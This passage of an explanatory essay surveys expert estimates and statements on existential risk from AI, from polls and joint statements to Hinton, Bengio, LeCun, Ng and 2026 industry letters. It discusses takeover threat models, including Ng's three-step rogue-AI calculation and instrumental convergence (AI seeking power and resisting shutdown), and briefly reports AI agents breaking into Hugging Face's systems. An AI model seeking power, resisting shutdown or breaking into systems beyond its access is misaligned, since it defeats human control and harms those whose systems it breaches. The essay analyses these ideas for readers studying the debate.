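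Lowering the threshold for a catastrophe produces more alarming results. In late 2025, researchers asked 272 experts about 24 risks from AI in a Delphi study, a survey in several rounds that lets participants reconsider their answers. The University of Queensland (2026) reports that the experts gave 18 of these risks more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if nobody acts to reduce them, and five of them more than 10% even with practical countermeasures. But the study counted a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or a global collapse of democracy as a catastrophe, so a purely financial disaster could qualify without killing anyone. Even a million deaths is only about one eight-hundredth of the toll the institute's panel was asked about.

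### People who work on AI safety and governance

Specialists in AI risk usually give higher estimates. In May 2021 a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit known for its pessimism, polled about 117 people who worked on long-term risks at MIRI, OpenAI, DeepMind and several other organizations. The 44 who replied gave a median probability of 30%, and a mean of 40%, that the future would be drastically worse than it could have been as a result of AI systems not doing what the people deploying them intended. That outcome is broader than extinction or disempowerment, since it could include a pleasant future that falls far short of its potential.

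Clarke, Carlier and Schuett (2021), in *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, got lower figures from a similar group. In August 2020 they wrote to 135 safety and governance researchers, and 75 replied. The median probability of an existential catastrophe due to AI at any time was 10%, and the mean was 23%. The median for the next 50 years was 5%. These estimates should have been higher than the other group's, because they included deliberate misuse of AI as well as systems that fail to do what people intend.

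Part of the explanation is probably who replied. MIRI staff were 5 of the 27 people who named an employer in the first poll and 1 of 43 in the second. In the first poll, they gave an average of about 80%, compared with about 21% for OpenAI staff. The format may also have mattered. Clarke and his colleagues offered a list of probabilities with fourteen options below 10% and only two above 90%, which could have made low answers seem more normal.

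They mainly wanted to learn which paths to catastrophe these researchers considered most likely. They concluded that the field should examine the likelihood of different scenarios in more detail, because most had received little scrutiny. In 2021, people who agreed that AI was dangerous still had much to work out about how the danger would arise.

The most recent poll of this kind was taken in February 2026, before the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in the field. Among the 59 attendees who agreed to share their answers, the median probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and the mean was 34%. The question did not mention AI, so the answers also cover pandemics, nuclear war and other causes. Some attendees distinguished between the two outcomes, and one put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment.

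Every attendee answered at least 5%, the median answer in the AI Impacts surveys. Specialists may be more worried because they know the arguments and evidence better. Or they may have specialized because they were already worried. People who find the case for AI risk weak will rarely make a career of it, and will not be invited to a summit on existential security.

Selection must explain some of the difference, because the organizers chose people for their work on these risks. Knowing the arguments may also contribute, but it does not lead people to any particular number. Nearly all the attendees must have known the main arguments, yet their answers ranged from 5% to 95%. They also disagreed about priorities. On average they leaned slightly toward spending less on the danger of AI seizing power against human wishes, while 43 of the 59 wanted more effort to prevent people from using AI to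 seize power.

### Does unfamiliarity explain the lack of concern?

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people to investigate the reasons for these differences. (P(doom) is an informal term for a person's estimate of the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe.) Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly NeurIPS authors, along with about 100 doctoral students, some LinkedIn contacts and participants in the Cambridge safety fellowship that funded his work. About one in ten replied. Two-thirds of the respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were safety researchers.

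Field found two clusters of beliefs. People in the first see AI as a controllable tool. They tend to think that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always switch them off, and that talk of catastrophe is overstated. People in the second see advanced AI as an uncontrollable agent that will develop a drive to preserve itself.

About 78% of respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks (the body of the paper has 77%). This is a modest claim, since it gives no probability and does not mention extinction. In the same survey, 43% agreed that catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated, so at least a fifth of respondents must have agreed with both statements, which are compatible.

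The most quoted result concerns "instrumental convergence", the idea that most goals give an agent reason to seek power and avoid shutdown. Field writes in his abstract that only 21% of respondents had heard of the term, but his detailed results show that at least 37% had. In those results, 21% knew it well or fairly well, about 16% knew a little, and 63% had either never heard of it or only heard of it. Many respondents who were unfamiliar with the term may still have known the idea, because 51% of all respondents agreed that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced AI.

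People who knew the term "instrumental convergence" were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated, and Field suggests that some skepticism comes more from unfamiliarity with safety research than from disagreement with it. The correlation was weak, at −0.23, so differences in familiarity account statistically for about 5% of the variation in answers. It also cannot show whether reading about instrumental convergence makes people worried or worried people are more likely to read about it. The roughly ten safety researchers, whom Field recruited mainly through the fellowship, knew the vocabulary and strongly rejected the claim that the risks are overstated, so they could account for much of a correlation this small.

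Field also ran an experiment to test whether reading warnings about technology changes people's opinions. He randomly assigned respondents to read one of three warnings or an ordinary news article about AI, then asked for their opinions again. None of the texts changed opinions by a statistically significant amount. But each person read only a short excerpt, and only 87 people reached this stage, or about 22 per text, so an effect would have had to be large to show up.

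The results of the institute's 2023 project are harder to explain by unfamiliarity with the arguments. Its skeptics spent a median of 80 hours on the subject and could state the other side's case well, yet their final risk estimate was 0.12%. Learning more about the arguments did not make these skeptics more concerned, though most of them were superforecasters, and AI researchers might respond differently.

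In Field's survey, safety researchers were somewhat less familiar than other respondents with standard machine learning concepts. Researchers who build AI systems can better judge what current methods can do, while safety researchers have thought longer about how far more capable systems might go wrong. Superforecasters have the best record of prediction, but mostly on political and economic questions that resolved within a couple of years. No group has a record of forecasting events like human extinction, so there is no neutral way to decide whose estimate should count as the expert one.

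## Joint statements, scientific reports and prominent researchers

Readers can't tell from a joint statement what share of the field agrees with it, but they can see who signed it and judge how much those people know, which isn't possible with an anonymous survey.

### The extinction statement of 2023

On May 30, 2023, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit in San Francisco, published the 22-word *Statement on AI Risk*. Its signers agreed that the world should treat reducing the risk of extinction from AI as "a global priority", alongside work on pandemics, nuclear war and other dangers to whole societies. According to the preamble, one aim was to create "common knowledge" of how many experts took the worst risks seriously.

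The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among the statement's signers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists in the world, along with Stuart Russell and his textbook co-author, Peter Norvig. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic also signed, but nobody from Meta's leadership did. The New York Times' *AI Poses Risk of Extinction Industry Leaders Warn* (2023) noted that Yann LeCun, who then led Meta's AI research, had not signed.

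The sentence goes further than the 2015 open letter or the Asilomar principles because it mentions extinction and says that reducing this risk should be a high priority. It gives no probability and proposes no policy, so even a chief executive who intends to keep building more powerful systems can sign it. The signatures can show only that many eminent people think extinction from AI is one of the world's most important problems, although the press release presented the coalition as "establishing" that it is.

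### Hinton and Bengio change their minds

In the spring of 2023, the concern became much harder to call a fringe view. Hinton had believed that machines more intelligent than people were decades away. He now thought, without much confidence, that they might be 5 to 20 years away, and he left Google so that he could speak freely about the danger. Bengio signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. Matuschak (2023), in *Many eminent AI scientists fear (various kinds of) AI risk*, quotes him as saying, "I probably would not have signed such a letter a year ago". Bengio said that an unexpected acceleration had changed his opinion.

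Hinton and Bengio were both reacting to what they had seen AI do. In December 2023, Bengio reminded US senators that the most advanced model of 2019 could not reliably count to ten (Bengio, 2023, *Written Statement of Professor Yoshua Bengio*). This is good evidence of fast progress, but weaker evidence that the result would be dangerous. Still, the two had shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honor, with LeCun for the methods behind modern AI, so nobody could plausibly say they didn't understand the technology.

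Bengio's and Hinton's own estimates are much higher than the typical survey answer. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page on the website of a book that argues for halting superintelligence, quotes Bengio in 2023 giving about a 20% probability that AI "turns out catastrophic". Hinton said in 2024 that he personally put the existential threat above 50% but usually gave 10% to 20% in public to take account of colleagues who thought it lower. His public figure therefore partly reflects other experts' opinions, so listing it as an independent estimate counts some of those experts twice.

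Neither Hinton nor Bengio has returned to his earlier view. *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) describes LeCun as the only one of the three 2018 Turing Award laureates who is not deeply concerned about AI's risks.

### LeCun and Ng

LeCun and Andrew Ng are still the most quoted skeptics. LeCun called the idea that AI threatens humanity "preposterously ridiculous" in June 2023. In October 2026 he told Forlini that he wasn't worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. (The headline applies his other phrase, "zero concerns", to extinction as well, but in the article it refers to recent incidents with rogue agents, including one in July when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems.)

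Ng's argument has changed over the years. In 2015 he compared preventing evil AI to "combating overpopulation on the planet Mars", which might become a pressing problem in hundreds of years (Jezebel, *The case against killer robots*). He repeated the comparison in 2016 (Higginbotham, *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job*) and again at Stanford in 2017. He was arguing then that it was too early to worry. In June 2023, after the CAIS statement, he said he could see no danger to worry about. "I don't see how it can lead to human extinction," he wrote in a post, and he asked people who disagreed to explain it to him (Fox Business, *Coursera co-founder Andrew Ng argues AI poses no 'meaningful risk'*).

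Six months of conversations did not persuade him. In December 2023 he spoke at the same Senate forum as Bengio. His *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum* includes the line "I don't see any plausible path for AI to lead to human extinction." To show how one might estimate the risk, he broke an AI takeover into three steps and guessed an upper limit for each over the next 100 years:

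- a leading AI system goes rogue and adopts a goal that involves wiping out humanity (1 in 1,000);
- other leading AI systems fail to raise the alarm or stop it (1 in 100);
- the rogue system gains the ability to kill everyone (1 in 100).

Multiplying these gives 1 in 10 million. Ng called the calculation hypothetical and some of its assumptions debatable. *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction* (Constantin, 2026) omits this qualification and reports the number as Ng's estimate. Ng did add that he believed the real risk was "vanishingly small".

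His method requires people to state what they think would have to happen, which a bare percentage doesn't. But the result depends almost entirely on the guessed probabilities. If each step had a 37% chance, the product would be about 5%, the median in the AI Impacts surveys. The steps are also connected, because an AI capable enough to get past the other systems would probably be better than most at obtaining weapons. Anyone who estimates each step without assuming that the earlier ones have happened will get an overall probability that is too low.

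Ng hasn't moved since. In September 2026 he told Bloomberg TV that warnings of extinction were "much more science fiction than science".

### The case that extinction is very unlikely

Four AI researchers made a fuller case in 2023. Three of them work at Mila, the Montreal institute that Bengio founded. In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues accept for the sake of argument that superintelligence will arrive, and ask how it could kill everyone. They argue that one species wipes out another by competing with it for resources, hunting it or altering its environment, and that AI does none of these things to people. In their view, AI depends on people for electricity, chips and data centers, so a superintelligent system would have good reason to keep people alive. It could do without them only if mining, shipping, chipmaking and power generation were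 all fully automated, and people could intervene at every major step in that direction.

In Seoul on October 12, 2026, LeCun also said that AI advances gradually in many separate areas, so no all-powerful system could suddenly appear and rule humanity, according to 박 (2026), in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*. He thinks that with proper safety standards, developing AI is safer than building jet aircraft.

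These arguments are strong against sudden extinction in the near future but weaker against a slow and permanent loss of human power, because companies may automate those industries to save money, and a checkpoint only helps if somebody stops there. LeCun's confidence also depends on better engineering than he sees around him. He told Forlini that OpenAI's test environments were "leaky and horribly designed" and that many AI labs lack a basic understanding of cybersecurity. In Seoul, he said that current AI mostly reproduces existing human knowledge, except in mathematics and software development. That is a large exception, because writing software is much of what AI researchers do, and the fear of rapid acceleration is that AI will take over their work.

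### What the skeptics claim about the majority

In 2023 LeCun wrote that the most common reaction of AI researchers to "prophecies of doom" was "face palming", and that people terrified of human-level AI are "rarely the people who actually build AI models". If the first remark means that most researchers dismiss the risk, the AI Impacts surveys contradict it, since their median estimates of the risk were 5% or more. But most respondents also blamed concern about AI largely on misunderstandings, which partly supports him.

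Richards and colleagues suspect that most AI researchers would oppose shutting down the field or regulating it like nuclear weapons research, and conclude that these researchers must, at some level, consider extinction a remote prospect. This doesn't follow, because people may keep working in a field they consider dangerous in the hope of making it safer, or because they expect others to go ahead without them. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%, in a post reproduced in Marcus (2026), *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind gives extinction at least a 10% chance and calls that "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Both have stayed at companies that build frontier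 AI.

In his Senate statement, Ng objected to "taking the average of people's opinions", arguing that people overestimate the odds of very unlikely disasters. He made no claim about what the majority believes. The experiment by Karger and colleagues with answer formats gives his argument some support. In June 2023, however, Analytics India Magazine reported that Ng and Hinton agreed AI researchers needed to reach a consensus like the one among climate scientists, which implies that neither thought the field already had one.

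### The objection that extinction talk is a distraction

Other critics object to the question itself. In March 2023 Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who had written a well-known paper on the dangers of large language models, published a reply to the pause letter. They argued that the letter dwelt on hypothetical risks and ignored harms that companies were already causing, including the exploitation of workers, mass theft of data and the concentration of power. In 2026 Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute similarly said that Anthropic's safety policies had always given too much attention to possible future catastrophes and too little to the harm its current products could do.

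The usual reply is that society can work on both. Dan Hendrycks, the director of CAIS, argued this in the 2023 press release, calling for action on misinformation and malicious use as well as extinction. Richards and colleagues answer that governments pass only so many laws a year, and that making something a global priority takes attention away from something else. They add that the two goals can conflict directly, since restricting the open release of AI models might help prevent a rogue system but could also protect monopolies and make AI less transparent. Their objection has force for policies like that one, but very little for measures both camps support, such as keeping AI out of the chain of command for nuclear weapons.

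Critics disagree about whether talk of extinction serves the companies, and if so, how. Ng told the senators that large companies hype fear to get rules that would "pull up the ladder" behind them. Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the industry, thinks that such warnings bring in billions from investors. LeCun, on the other hand, calls them "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine". Hinton replied to Ng in an October 2023 post, quoted by SiliconANGLE (2023), that he had left Google so that he could speak freely. That is a good answer to the charge that companies invented the fear, but it doesn't address Marcus's point, because a sincere warning can still make investors think that a product is powerful.

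Rejecting this way of talking about AI is different from giving extinction a low probability. Ng gives it a low probability. Richards and colleagues do both, but still want some research on extinction to continue. Gebru and her co-authors gave no probability in their reply, so they should not be counted as answering 0%.

### Texts that scientists negotiated

Co-authoring a paper is stronger evidence of agreement than signing a single sentence, because co-authors have to accept many claims at once. Bengio, Hinton, the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao and 22 co-authors published *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* in *Science* in May 2024. They warned of large-scale social harm, malicious use and an irreversible loss of human control over AI. They also agreed that companies and public funders should spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use.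 But the group included only people willing to write such a paper together, and they acknowledged in the abstract that researchers had no consensus on how to manage extreme risks.

The International Dialogues on AI Safety are small, invitation-only meetings of Chinese and Western scientists that began in 2023. At the Beijing meeting in March 2024, participants agreed on several "red lines", including that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. Bengio, Hinton, Russell and Yao all signed the statement. The meetings show that the concern extends beyond California and the effective altruism movement. However, they involve many of the same people as the *Science* paper, so the statement and the paper are not independent evidence.

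The International AI Safety Report has the best claim to represent a range of expert opinion. More than 100 experts contribute to it, and over 30 countries and international organizations nominate members of its advisory panel, although having Bengio as chair might suggest a bias toward alarm. The report summarizes evidence and makes no policy recommendations. For the second edition, published in February 2026, the contributing experts agreed on what loss of control means and which abilities an AI system would need to cause it, but not on how likely it is. The report notes that some experts consider it implausible while others take it very seriously.

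### The statements of 2026

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that AI may soon automate AI research, and that there is a "real risk" of progress accelerating beyond people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to slow such progress. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, and they did not mention extinction.

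The statement is most relevant to LeCun's claim that the people who build AI are rarely the ones who fear it. The signers include the chief scientists of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta AI, although Meta's leaders did not sign in 2023. A copy of the signatures from July 28, posted by akrolsmir (2026) in *Pacing the Frontier*, lists 1,134 people, of whom 533 worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta. Google is far larger than Anthropic, so the total reflects opinion inside Anthropic more than opinion across the industry. Nearly a quarter of the signers were anonymous, and not all of the named ones do research.

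The signatories also had different reasons. In the comments published with the statement, Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "to survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race". Laura Weidinger of Google wrote about governance and the public interest and did not mention survival.

On November 18, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, CAIS released the second statement of the year, *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signers accuse Anthropic of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing to build it first, and conclude that the company "is not a safe AI company". *AISN #86* reports that more than 1,000 people had signed by November 24 (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

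The signatories do not share a view of extinction. Nate Soares co-wrote a book arguing that superintelligence would kill everyone, while Marcus had called extinction scenarios "absurd end-of-the-world fantasies" two months before signing. Other signatories include Thomas Dietterich, who complained of the "AI-doomer" perspective in AI Impacts' questions, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to speed AI up. Hendrycks said that the coalition's members "disagree on almost everything" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *'Not a safe AI company'*). Most of the people listed on the statement's website aren't AI researchers. They include novelists, law professors, several pure mathematicians and a former prime minister of Nepal. The signatories agree on a judgment about one company's conduct, which someone can accept while thinking that the chance of extinction is zero.

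The statement makes no claim about expert opinion, but one of its supporters, the Future of Life Institute, does. The institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) begins with "Experts agree" and says that the rush to build self-improving AI "will rapidly create systems we cannot control". Anthony Aguirre, the institute's president, added that "most experts" believe people will lose control if they let AI systems improve themselves autonomously. The institute cites no survey for either claim. The employees who signed in July, many of whom work on these systems every day, had called the same outcome a risk.
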